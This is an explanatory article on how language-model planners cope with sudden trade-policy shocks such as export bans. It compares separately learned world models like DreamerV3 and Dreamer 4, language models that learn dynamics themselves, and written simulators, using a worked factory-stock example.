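# Language-model planners under sudden policy changes, and whether learned world models can ground them

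## Planning, policy shocks and the grounding gap

A language-model planner is a system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, reads a description of a situation and chooses the next action or sequence of actions. Researchers have tried such planners on kitchen robots, web shopping, software repair and simulated supply chains. In most of these trials, the rules of the environment do not change while the planner works. In trade, however, a government can ban an export, raise a tariff or withdraw a licence overnight. A policy shock is an abrupt change in government rules or taxes that alters which actions work. A planner can respond to a shock with a plan that sounds sensible but isn't feasible given the stock, capacity and delivery times. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how to fix it.

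### The planning loop

Most language-model planners use a loop that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) set out. The model reads an observation, writes a few lines of reasoning, issues an action and reads the result. All of this goes into a text log, which the model rereads at the next turn. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) treats this loop as the template for later agents.

Yao and colleagues describe reasoning as enlarging the planner's set of actions. If A is the set of things the planner can do to its environment and L is the set of all possible text, the planner chooses from A ∪ L. Choosing an item from L, which they call a thought, changes only the log and returns no observation. A planner can therefore reason at length about a warehouse without learning anything new about its contents.

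Looking things up helps a language model avoid inventing facts. Yao and colleagues tested this on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining information from several Wikipedia passages. They classified by hand 50 wrong answers from a model that only reasoned and 50 from one that could also search. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of failures without search and none with it. Reasoning errors, such as repeating the same step over and over, made up a larger share of failures with search (47%) than without it (16%). But a Wikipedia search returns its answer immediately, while a purchasing decision may take weeks to show whether it was right.

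### States, actions, dynamics and constraints

The usual formal model of the loop is the Markov decision process. A state s contains everything about the environment that affects what happens next. The planner takes an action a, receives a reward R(s, a), and the environment moves to a new state s′. The dynamics, P(s′ | s, a), are the probability of each next state given the current state and action. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command to turn off the lights, where the lights go off with 90% probability and a network fault leaves them on with 10% probability. The planner's task is to maximize the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. If there are constraints, it must use only permitted actions.

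In practice, the planner seldom sees the full state. It receives a partial observation and has to keep updating its belief about the rest. For example, a purchasing planner may have access to the stock ledger but not the supplier's order book. The dynamics are even harder to obtain. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability* (2025), the planner receives the list of actions and the reward in ordinary language, but the states and dynamics are unknown or only partly known.

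A world model fills that gap. It predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and an action. Running it for several steps produces a rollout, a predicted sequence of events that the planner can inspect before committing to a plan. Some world models are learned from data. A latent world model is a learned model that predicts in a compressed internal representation instead of raw observations. A written model is a simulator, solver, rule check or program whose assumptions people can read and edit.

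The word "policy" has two meanings here. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a policy is a mapping from situations to actions, usually written π. In trade, a policy is what a government permits, taxes or forbids. *ReflectiChain* (Luo, 2026) uses both meanings in its objective, which is to find the π with the highest expected reward such that every action satisfies C_policy, the constraints in the government's text. "Decision rule" is a safer name for the mapping because it reserves "policy" for the government's rules.

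### Kinds of change

An environment is non-stationary when its dynamics, rewards or constraints change over time. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulating such environments, represents the dynamics as P(s′ | s, a, θ), where θ stands for whatever can change. In one of its test worlds, θ is the slipperiness of a frozen lake. For a factory, it might be the number of parts arriving per order. The paper considers what changes, how it changes, whether the agent can detect the change, and whether the agent learns the new value of θ.

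Drift and shock differ in how θ changes. A supplier's deliveries might slip by a day or two each month under gradual drift, but they stop under a shock. *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) formalizes the simplest shock as a single change point at which one set of dynamics and rewards replaces another. Theorists tend to regard shocks as easier to handle than drift. An appendix to *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) explains that the environment is stationary between abrupt changes, so ordinary methods apply to each stretch separately, whereas continual or slow change is considerably harder to handle. But each stretch must be long enough to learn from, and a firm under an export ban may get only one important decision before its stock runs out.

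A planner is told about an announced change but must detect an unannounced one from the results of its actions, as when a supplier under quiet political pressure stops answering. Notice can be more or less detailed. Keplinger and colleagues let the experimenter send only a flag that something has changed, the flag plus the size of the change, or an up-to-date model of the environment. Of the eleven earlier formal models they tabulate, only two give the agent the current values of what has changed, while four give notice without the values. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) describes a grid game that works roughly like those four. Every 25 steps the game's "weather" can change how reliable movement is, and the log that the model reads can record the shift without giving the new odds.

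A published export ban is an announced change in this sense, and it is announced in prose. Most planners work instead with instructions, which state what somebody wants and stay fixed for the length of the task. *A Signal Contract for Online Language Grounding and Discovery in Decision-Making* (2025) contrasts such instructions with reports that arrive during the task and change which actions are feasible. A report of a ban means that part of the planner's information about the world is out of date, and the planner has to work out which part.

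A new constraint removes an action from the permitted set but leaves the physical world unchanged. Under an emissions cap, for example, the lorries still run, but the firm may not run as many. A change in dynamics leaves the action permitted but alters its effect, as when a flood closes a port. A tariff with no further effects changes only the reward, because the same order brings the same parts at a higher price.

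An export ban usually changes both constraints and dynamics. The exporter faces a new constraint because it may no longer ship. The buyer abroad can often still place an order, but nothing arrives, so the buyer's dynamics have changed. The buyer may also face new constraints, for instance if the rules forbid buying the same goods through a third country. A planner that tracks only permissions will stop ordering from the banned supplier but may still miscount its stock. If a planner tracks only physical flows, it may break the law by using the third-country route, since the goods do arrive that way. The formal literature fits this case imperfectly. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2023) allows dynamics and rewards to change arbitrarily at unknown times but assumes that the set of available actions stays constant. A forbidden order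 can remain in that set as an action that brings nothing, but a substitute supplier whom nobody had considered before the ban is harder to accommodate.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those it is used in. The adaptation gap is the drop in success rate on a task when its familiar environment changes.

### A factory under an export ban

A factory uses 100 parts a week and has 300 in stock. Today a foreign government bans its only supplier from exporting them. A substitute supplier can deliver 60 a week, but only after the factory's engineers spend six weeks qualifying (testing and approving) its parts. How many parts can the factory use over the next ten weeks? Without the ban, it could use 1,000.

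Next week's stock is this week's stock, plus deliveries, minus parts used. If qualification starts at the beginning of week w, and w is less than 5, the substitute delivers for 5 − w of the ten weeks and the total is 300 + 60 × (5 − w). If w is 5 or more, the substitute delivers nothing in the ten weeks and the total is 300.

| Qualification starts | Parts from the substitute | Total over ten weeks | Idle weeks if the factory uses stock at full speed |
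|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 (now) | 240 | 540 | 3 |
| Week 2 | 180 | 480 | 4 |
| Week 3 | 120 | 420 | 5 |
| Week 4 | 60 | 360 | 6 |
| Never | 0 | 300 | 7 |

With an immediate start, the factory can avoid the three idle weeks by rationing its stock to 50 parts a week for the six weeks until the first delivery. Rationing doesn't increase the total, but it spreads the parts out, which matters if stopping and restarting the line is expensive.

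If the factory runs at full speed, no problem is visible under any of these plans for the first three weeks. A planner that waits to observe a problem will see an empty shelf at the start of week 4, begin qualification then, and finish with 360 parts instead of the 540 it could have had. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) addresses this interval between when an agent detects a change and when it has a new decision rule. In the factory, each week of delay up to the fourth reduces output by 60 parts, and further delay makes no difference within the ten weeks.

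The ban will specify a product, a destination and a date, but none of these numbers can be found in its text or inferred from it. The stock figure is in the factory's ledger, the six weeks are an estimate by its engineers, and the 60 parts come from the substitute's quotation. The advice to "qualify an alternative supplier at once and manage existing inventory" is the same whether qualification takes six weeks or twelve, but following it adds 240 parts over the period in the first case and none in the second.

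A small written model produced the table, and each row summarises a rollout. Anyone who doubts the six-week figure can change it and recalculate. A model that had learned from the factory's past deliveries would instead predict that an order to the old supplier brings 100 parts. The ban has made that prediction false, which is a case of distribution shift. If a planner kept ordering from the banned supplier because those orders score well in the model, that would be model exploitation, which means choosing actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them.

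### The grounding gap

The grounding gap is the difference between how good a plan sounds and what it yields when someone carries it out. The plan "Use existing stock first, then qualify a substitute if the ban persists" may well sound more prudent than spending money on engineers today, but it yields 180 fewer parts if the stock runs down at full speed first.

The term "grounding gap" is recent, and people use it loosely. Luo (2026) applied it to language-model planners under export bans in *From Topology to Trajectory*, a paper on a simulated semiconductor supply chain. The word "grounding" was already vague. Chandu, Bisk and Black (2021) found in *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* that language researchers used it for any linking of text to data or to something other than text. Two other papers use "grounding gap" for things unrelated to whether a plan works. In *Grounding Gaps in Language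 Model Generations* (2023), the gap is that models were on average 77.5% less likely than people to produce the moves by which speakers in a conversation establish what they both understand. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), it is a difference in how models and humans anchor the meaning of abstract concepts.

Two other uses of the term come closer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the imprecise mapping from language to goals, states, actions and rewards, which a more detailed description does not necessarily make more precise. *ACCORD* (2026) applies it to agents that act on a mistaken or incomplete picture of their environment. Acting before gathering the necessary facts caused 8 of 30 failures by a GPT-5-mini agent on simulated household tasks, and 11 of 30 on everyday app tasks. These samples are small. A planner that recommends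 a supplier without checking how long qualification takes makes the same mistake.

Researchers had observed the grounding gap before it had that name. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) asked language models for plans for 88 household tasks, such as making breakfast. They measured separately whether human judges thought the steps would accomplish the task and whether a household simulator could execute them. The largest GPT-3 model scored 77.86% with the judges, above the 70.05% for plans written by people, but the simulator could execute only 7.79% of its plans. When the researchers translated each step into the nearest action that the simulator accepted, executability rose to 73.05% but the judges' score fell to 66.13%.

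The 7.79% figure overstates the problem for a factory. Many plans failed because the simulator did not recognise a word or phrasing, and the model had no view of the rooms it was planning for. GPT-3 is also long out of date. *GroundAct* (2025) tested 15 later models on whether they could infer from the state of an environment that an action was feasible. It still found distinct weaknesses, and giving the models more information about the environment did not help uniformly.

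Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, used the distinction to choose actions for a kitchen robot. For each of the robot's skills, such as picking up a sponge, the language model supplied the probability that the skill was a useful next step, which they call task-grounding. A separately learned function supplied the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's present state, or world-grounding. The robot multiplied the two probabilities and took the skill with the highest product. A suggestion to use a vacuum cleaner scores near zero if there isn't one in the room, however reasonable it sounds.

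Checking whether the next step can succeed would catch an order to a supplier that cannot deliver. It would not solve the factory's main problem, because starting qualification is equally feasible in week 1 and week 4. The consequence that separates the two appears six weeks later, so only a prediction over several weeks can expose the wrong timing. The grounding gap therefore covers both steps that cannot be carried out and feasible steps taken at the wrong time or in the wrong amount.

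### Three views of the remedy

Researchers disagree about how a planner should predict what will happen. Some would use a separately learned world model, and *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) treats learned dynamics as central to good decisions. Others would have the language model learn the dynamics itself, and *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a search procedure in which a language model already makes the predictions. A third group prefers a simulator, solver or rule check written by people or programs. Researchers also disagree about whether planners fail because they lack a model of the dynamics or because they don't recognize that the environment has changed. *Belief-State Engine* suggests another possible cause, that planners lack a compact summary of everything in the history that bears on the next decision. The other disputes are over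 whether a world model helps in a simulated export ban, whether a learned model still works after the change it is meant to handle, and whether any gain carries over to real, high-stakes decisions.

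## The case for a separate learned world model

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that an agent cannot plan reliably without a model of how the world responds to its actions. Most of the experimental support comes from Danijar Hafner and his co-authors, mainly at Google DeepMind, who built the Dreamer agents. These agents learn a world model and then practise inside it. LeCun's examples come from video, robots and physics, and the Dreamer agents mostly play video games or move simulated robots, so neither line of work started from problems like trade.

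### LeCun's argument

The argument starts with what text leaves out. A news report may mention that a factory changed suppliers after a ban, but it seldom records what the factory ordered and when, how much arrived, or what a different order would have brought. A language model trained on such reports learns how people describe outcomes. LeCun (2024) claimed in lecture slides that most human and animal knowledge is non-verbal, and that language models are fluent but have only a limited model of the world. He also listed mathematics and tool use among their weaknesses, though he was judging systems that are now more than two years old. Felicia, Bryant and colleagues (2026) make a narrower claim about space in *From Perception to Action*, a survey by staff of the company AtlasPro AI. They argue that a system that can match pictures to words may still lack the geometry and physics needed to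 tell whether a robot's grasp is feasible.

Planning also needs predictions that depend on the action taken. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, describes how a planner with a world model can specify a target state and use an optimisation procedure to find the actions that lead there, even in a situation it has never met. LeCun says a pure language model contains no such search, so its developers have to train it for every situation it may encounter. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes him as calling the prediction of an action's consequences "the only way to build an agentic system that is reliable".

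LeCun concedes that some newer systems, which he no longer counts as pure language models, generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best. The dispute then becomes what the second network should score. If it scores the text of each plan, it may choose the one that sounds best, and the grounding gap remains. With a world model, the score depends on the state that the model predicts each plan would produce.

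In lecture slides from April, LeCun (2026) described a planner built around a world model. The world model produces a rollout of predicted states. A task objective scores how well those states accomplish the task, and "guardrail" objectives implement safety constraints. A search procedure then looks for the action sequence with the best result. An export ban would fit this design fairly well, because the guardrails could encode the legal rules and the world model could account for the missing deliveries.

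The last premise is that a system has to learn the dynamics from experience, but advocates differ on how. Most Dreamer agents learned by acting. In his position paper, summarized in *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence* (2022), LeCun asks how machines can learn to represent the world, predict and act "largely by observation". Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* bases this on the enormous background knowledge that people and animals seem to pick up about how the world works.

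A model trained only to predict what it has observed may learn which events go together without learning what would happen under a different action. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, takes this known limit from the theory of causal inference. Suppose a buyer places rush orders only when a supplier is already running late. The records will show rush orders followed by late deliveries, and a model trained on them may predict that rush orders cause delay. Correcting this requires either records in which the actions varied for other reasons or assumptions about cause and effect. A more defensible version of the premise is therefore that a system can learn general regularities by watching, but needs some records that pair actions with their results.

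LeCun's case against predicting raw data rests on video, where nobody knows how to write down a useful probability distribution over all possible next frames. A purchasing planner doesn't face that difficulty, because a stock ledger holds only a few numbers. His point about searching over predicted consequences applies in full. But the premises don't establish that the world model must be separate from the language model, since a language model trained on actions and their results might satisfy them too. A simulator written by people would also predict the results of actions, without any learning.

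### How a Dreamer agent learns

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes DreamerV3, the third version of the Dreamer agent. The agent has three neural networks. The world model predicts the results of actions, the critic estimates how good those results are, and the actor chooses actions. All three train on the agent's stored experience while it continues to act.

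At each time step t, the agent receives an input xₜ, such as an image or a list of numbers. The world model processes it as follows.

1. The recurrent state hₜ summarises the past. The model computes it from the previous recurrent state, the previous latent and the previous action: hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁). In a factory, hₜ would have to record that qualification of a substitute began three weeks ago, because the stock count doesn't show it.
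2. The dynamics predictor uses hₜ alone to give a probability distribution over the current latent, p(zₜ | hₜ). This is the prior, the model's expectation before it has processed the new input.
3. The encoder combines hₜ with the actual input to give a second distribution, q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ). This is the posterior. The model draws the latent zₜ from it at random, as a set of discrete categories, which is why researchers call the latent stochastic.
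4. From hₜ and zₜ together, separate output networks, or heads, predict the reward rₜ and a continuation flag cₜ, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. A decoder reconstructs the input xₜ.

During training the model has both the prior and the posterior. In a rollout there are no future inputs to encode, so it has to draw each latent from the prior. The rollout is therefore only as good as the match between the two, and two of the three terms in the training loss enforce that match:

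L = E[ Σₜ ( L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep ) ]

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(rₜ | zₜ, hₜ) − ln p(cₜ | zₜ, hₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ)) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, xₜ) ‖ sg(p(zₜ | hₜ)) ])

The prediction loss L_pred is large when the model gives a low probability to the input, reward or continuation flag that actually occurred. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The symbol sg, for "stop-gradient", means that training treats what is inside the brackets as fixed. So L_dyn moves the prior towards the posterior, which improves the forecast, while L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the latent easier to forecast.

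If that second adjustment went too far, the latent would become perfectly predictable because it would contain nothing about the input. Hafner and colleagues guard against this by giving L_rep a tenth of the weight and ignoring any divergence below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). They also mix 1% of a uniform distribution into both the prior and the posterior so that neither can become deterministic.

The actor and critic then train on rollouts, which the researchers call imagined trajectories. Starting from a state in the stored experience, the actor chooses an action, the world model predicts the next latent and reward, and the process repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. The discount on later rewards is γ = 0.997 per step, so a reward about 230 steps away counts half as much as an immediate one. For rewards beyond the horizon, the agent relies on the critic's estimates vₜ. The training target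 for each state is

Rₜ = rₜ + γcₜ[ (1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁ ], with R_T = v_T at the end of the rollout.

The parameter λ sets how much the target Rₜ depends on the rewards in the rollout rather than the critic's estimate. The critic learns to predict Rₜ. The actor becomes more likely to choose actions whose Rₜ exceeded the critic's estimate, and it gets a small bonus for varying its choices so that it keeps exploring.

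The length of a step determines whether a six-week qualification finishes within the rollout. It would if each step were a week, and the actor would then learn from the parts it brought. With daily steps, qualification would take 42 steps and run past the end of the rollout, so any benefit of starting early would have to come from the critic's estimate.

DreamerV3 chooses each action by sampling from its actor, without looking ahead. LeCun (2022) called this kind of reactive choice Mode-1 and a planning cycle Mode-2. DreamerV3 uses its world model to train the actor, so after an overnight ban the actor would keep choosing as before until further training changed it. A planner that searches at decision time could use a corrected world model immediately.

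### What the Dreamer agents achieved

Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains with a single configuration, training each agent on one graphics processor. Their preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), gives results for each domain. On 57 Atari games, DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero, an earlier agent that also plans with a learned model, while using a fraction of the computing power. On 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, it did better after 100 million frames than two specialised agents did after a billion, though the designers of those agents were not aiming for data efficiency. On 26 Atari games with only two hours of play, it beat every method the researchers compared it with except EfficientZero, which uses search at decision time and several other refinements.

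The best-known result is in Minecraft, where finding a diamond requires obtaining 12 items in sequence by gathering materials and making tools. The reward is sparse, and every episode takes place in a new random world. Without human examples, all the DreamerV3 agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's speed. The researchers did, however, make blocks easier to break, because an agent that samples its actions at random has trouble holding a key down.

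In tests on 14 tasks, performance depended mostly on the training signal from reconstructing the input, and much less on the signals from predicting rewards and values. This supports learning dynamics separately from goals. For example, a tariff that changed only prices would leave intact most of what such a model had learned.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to play Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. One network compresses the video frames, and a larger one, a transformer like those used in language models, predicts the next compressed frame from the earlier frames and actions. Together the two networks have two billion parameters.

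In training, the model first learns to predict the videos, then the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining wood or a pickaxe. Finally, the agent improves its decision rule by reinforcement learning on rollouts, with a penalty for moving too far from the behaviour it learned from the recordings.

Two design details would matter for any firm that trained a model on its own records. Hafner and colleagues prevent the current task from influencing the predictions except through the actions. Otherwise, the model could learn that players usually achieve their goals, and predict success whatever the agent did. They also train the dynamics on an even sample of the recordings instead of on the successful stretches, so that the predictions aren't too optimistic. A purchasing model trained only on orders that arrived would be too optimistic about deliveries.

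Dreamer 4 obtained a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of 1,000 one-hour episodes in the real game, an iron pickaxe in 29% and a diamond in 0.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google, on the same recordings, and the resulting agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes. This is close to a direct test of LeCun's view, but the Gemma agent only imitated the players, while Dreamer 4 also practised. A version of Dreamer 4 that only imitated is a fairer comparison, and it also did better than the Gemma agent. For this task, learning to predict video gave a better starting point than Gemma's much larger general training. But the researchers supplied the order of the intermediate tasks, from gathering materials to finding diamonds, so the agent only had to work out how to carry out each one.

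The world model has its own weaknesses. A human player completed 14 of 16 tasks inside its simulation of the game, compared with 5 for the best earlier model. But the simulation stays consistent for only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. This is a minor flaw in a game, but a model that lost track of inventory would be of little use to the factory.

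Work on Dreamer models continues. The maintainers of *dreamerv3 torch*, an independent version of the DreamerV3 code, now direct users to R2-Dreamer, published at ICLR 2026.

### Reconstruction and abstraction

LeCun thinks that reconstructing the input is a mistake, because much of it is unpredictable detail. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in which an encoder turns the input into a representation and a predictor forecasts the representation of a later input, with no decoder to reproduce the pixels. The encoder can drop whatever it cannot predict. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which leaves out the positions of individual molecules. The risk is collapse, in which the encoder gives the same output for every input, making prediction trivial. The evidence on whether reconstruction is needed is mixed. DreamerV3 relied heavily on it, while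 *MuDreamer* (2024) adapts Dreamer to work without it. Kim argues that reconstruction helps when a task depends on geometry and hurts when it uses limited capacity on details irrelevant to action. He also notes that a representation can predict future observations well and still omit a distinction that matters for choosing an action. For a buyer, the supplier's country may be such a distinction. An encoder trained before the ban could reasonably have dropped it if it had never affected deliveries.

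### Joining a world model to a language model

Neither DreamerV3 nor a JEPA can process the text of a government notice, so a purchasing planner would need to combine a world model with a language model. Researchers have tried several ways to do this.

In the simplest arrangement, the language model proposes plans and the world model scores them. For each candidate, the world model runs a rollout of T steps and adds up the predicted rewards, r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r̂_{T−1}, plus a critic's estimate of what follows. The planner carries out the candidate with the highest total. This extends the one-step check of Ahn and colleagues' kitchen robot to consequences several weeks away. ReflectiChain, Luo's planner for simulated export bans, is one example. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes another, a robot system called FOREWARN. In FOREWARN, however, a vision-language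 model puts the predicted outcomes into words and ranks them, so the final judgement is again about text.

To score the factory's plans correctly, the world model would need the stock figure, the qualification time, the substitute's capacity and the fact that the old supplier now delivers nothing. The language model would have to turn its advice into dated actions, because "qualify a substitute soon" doesn't specify a week and so doesn't give a definite rollout. The method also can't find a plan that the language model never proposed. If every proposed plan delays action until the stock runs low, the world model will choose the best of those plans, even though all of them are bad.

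Another approach gives the world model itself a written description, L, of how the environment behaves, so that the dynamics become P(s′ | s, a, L). In *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions*, Nguyen and Lee (2025) built such a system, LED-WM, on DreamerV3 for a small grid game whose manual describes how each object moves. Their example is a cargo robot that reads that the floor is slippery and should therefore expect a pushed object to slide faster. Among earlier systems of this kind, EMMA-LWM needed expert demonstrations, and Reader ran a slow search before acting.

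This approach fits an announced policy shock best, since the notice of a ban could change the predictions on the day it is published. But the model would first have to learn from many examples how such notices affect deliveries. The factory would also have to add its engineers' estimate and the substitute's quotation to L.

A planner can also take its goal in language while modeling the dynamics without language. Li and colleagues did this with Grounded World Model (GWM), a system for controlling robot arms. Most latent world models for robots need a photograph of the desired result, which is hard to take before the robot has done the job. V-JEPA 2-AC, for example, needs two more photographs of intermediate stages for a single pick-and-place task. Li and colleagues instead started from a video-language embedding model, which is trained to find videos that match a written description. It turns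 both videos and sentences into lists of numbers, and more similar lists mean a better match.

GWM leaves the embedding model unchanged and trains only a predictor. Given the current image o and a candidate action sequence a, the predictor forecasts how the embedding model would encode the video of what happens next. The cost of the candidate is

C(a) = −⟨ B(P(E(o, R(a)))), B(ℓ, E(o)) ⟩

where ℓ is the instruction, R draws the robot's planned movements as a short series of images, E encodes the images, P is the trained predictor and B converts its output and the instruction into comparable lists. The angle brackets measure similarity, so the lowest cost belongs to the future that best fits the instruction. The training data consist of videos paired with actions, with no written labels.

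To test GWM, Li and colleagues built WISER, a simulated tabletop with four cubes and three printed images. Working out from an instruction which cube goes where might require general knowledge about animals, food or landmarks. WISER has 288 training tasks and 288 test tasks, and the test tasks use new images, instructions and cube colours. GWM completed 92% of the training tasks and 87% of the test tasks. After fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, ten vision-language-action models, which go directly from images and instructions to movements, averaged 90% on the training tasks and 22% on the test tasks. The best reached 47% on the test tasks.

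| Variant of GWM on WISER | Test tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 87% |
| Actual future in place of the predicted one | 93% |
| Predicts a single summary of the future video | 61% |
| Actions entered as numbers instead of drawings | 24% |
| Predicts pixels, then encodes them | 17% |
| No predictor | 9% |

Without a predictor, the result is about what choosing at random among the 12 candidates would give, so the forecasts clearly matter. But the test changed only what the instructions and images meant. The same 12 movements solved both sets of tasks, and GWM selected from movements in the demonstrations, while its competitors had to produce their own. WISER therefore shows that a world model can connect unfamiliar language to familiar dynamics, whereas a ban changes the dynamics. The 24% result also raises a difficulty for a purely learned approach, because drawing the planned movements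 requires an exact geometric description of the robot, which is a written model.

On a real robot arm, with new objects and camera angles, GWM completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place tasks, while a modular planner that combines a large vision-language model with conventional motion planning completed 52. The two systems share their grasping and motion-planning software, so the close result suggests that a learned world model can replace the large model's judgement of which action fits an instruction. The result doesn't show an advantage over conventional motion planning, because both systems used it.

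For the factory, the instruction could be "keep the line running as long as possible". GWM's cost function would then need a prediction covering ten weeks and an embedding that reliably ranks 540 parts above 480. Similarity to a sentence seems a poor measure of quantity, and a numerical reward would work better. Language goals make more sense when the aim is hard to quantify, such as keeping the goodwill of a supplier that may return after the ban.

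### The objection from plentiful interaction

DreamerV3 could practise in Minecraft for the equivalent of 58 days, and when it failed it started again in a new world. A factory cannot practise for an export ban this way, because it places perhaps one important order a week, each order has real costs, and it may never have faced a ban before. According to this objection, world models have succeeded in settings where practice is plentiful and failure does little harm, so their successes are weak evidence about rare and expensive decisions.

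Defenders can reply that recent systems need far less interaction. Dreamer 4 and GWM learned entirely from recordings. Hafner and colleagues also trained their model on all 2,541 hours of video with action labels for only 100 hours. It achieved 85% of the benefit of full labelling on one measure of prediction accuracy and 100% on another. With labels for only 10 hours, it achieved 53% and 75%. Meta's researchers trained the action-conditioned part of V-JEPA 2 on less than 62 hours of robot video, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. When Manyika asked about fields with sparse data, LeCun described the same approach in general terms: train a generic model on plentiful data from many sources, then fine-tune it on the little available for the case at hand. He called this a hope, and added the condition that the form of the data should not vary widely between sources.

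The reply refutes the claim that a world model must learn by trial and error, but it is less convincing about the amount of data. At 20 actions a second, 100 hours of play contain 7.2 million actions, while ten years of weekly orders contain about 520. This comparison somewhat overstates the factory's disadvantage, since a few stock figures are far easier to predict than video. A model might learn ordinary restocking from a few hundred orders, but those orders would still contain nothing about a ban.

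Another of Hafner and colleagues' experiments comes closer to that problem. Besides its ordinary region, Minecraft has two others, the Nether and the End, with different landscapes, blocks and items. The researchers trained a model on video from all three regions but gave it action labels only for the ordinary one. In the other two, it achieved 76% and 80% of the benefit of full labelling on the two measures. The model could therefore extend its knowledge of actions to places it had only observed, but in an earlier trial without any video of the Nether, predictions there were poor.

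The nearest equivalent for a purchasing planner would be records of stocks and deliveries at other firms during earlier bans, even if they left out the firms' orders. A model could learn from these records how stocks and deliveries change under a ban, and from the factory's own ledger what effect its orders normally have. The analogy is imperfect because a ban changes the effect of an order, while the controls in Minecraft work the same way in every region.

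Even with better data, small errors would compound, because each step of a rollout starts from the previous prediction. Felicia and colleagues list this as DreamerV3's main way of failing. Dreamer 4's network predicts the clean frame at each step instead of the direction of a correction, a change made specifically to slow the buildup of errors. In the factory, a model that overestimated deliveries by 5 parts a week would be off by 50 parts after ten weeks, nearly as much as the factory loses by starting qualification a week late.

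## The case that the language model can learn the dynamics itself

A planner needs predictions that depend on its actions, and the language model could make them itself, without a second network. Its text log already records actions and their results, and predicting the next observation is much like predicting the next words of any other text. A model that learned the dynamics this way could read a notice of an export ban and forecast deliveries with the same weights. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats language models as implicit world models, alongside latent world models and models that predict raw observations. Support for this view comes from a theorem about capable agents and from experiments with text environments, websites and unfamiliar games.

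### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned the dynamics of its environment, even if nobody gave it a world model. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent sees the whole state and can reach any state from any other, and that the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change.

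A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state, taking an action there and getting a particular result. Its depth, n, is the number of sub-goals. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault, so it has to judge which is more likely to work.

The agent must satisfy a regret condition for all goals up to depth n:

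P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible agent. The condition applies only to performance, not to how the agent works or was trained.

The proof recovers the transition probabilities by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose a researcher wants to know how likely an order from a certain supplier is to arrive on time. The researcher gives the agent the goal of placing ten orders and correctly predicting, with its first action, whether more than r will arrive on time. If the true probability is 70%, "more than six" has a 65% chance of being right, so an optimal agent chooses it. When r rises to seven, "at most seven" has a 62% chance and the agent switches. The switch at seven out of ten gives an estimate of 0.7. The researcher needs only the agent's first choice for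 each value of r and doesn't have to place any orders. A suboptimal agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less precise.

The estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each order in the example uses two sub-goals and the opening choice uses one, so a goal with ten orders has depth 21. The table gives the largest possible error for other depths.

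| Goal depth n | P = 0.9, δ = 0.1 | P = 0.9, δ = 0.9 | P = 0.01, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.066 |
| 51 | 0.063 | 0.19 | 0.021 |
| 501 | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.0066 |

The middle column describes an agent that may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible one. If it reaches that level on goals of depth 501, it must still have learned a 90% probability to within 6 percentage points. But for a rare event with a 1% probability, the possible error at depth 51 is about twice that probability, so an agent can satisfy the condition while treating the event as impossible.

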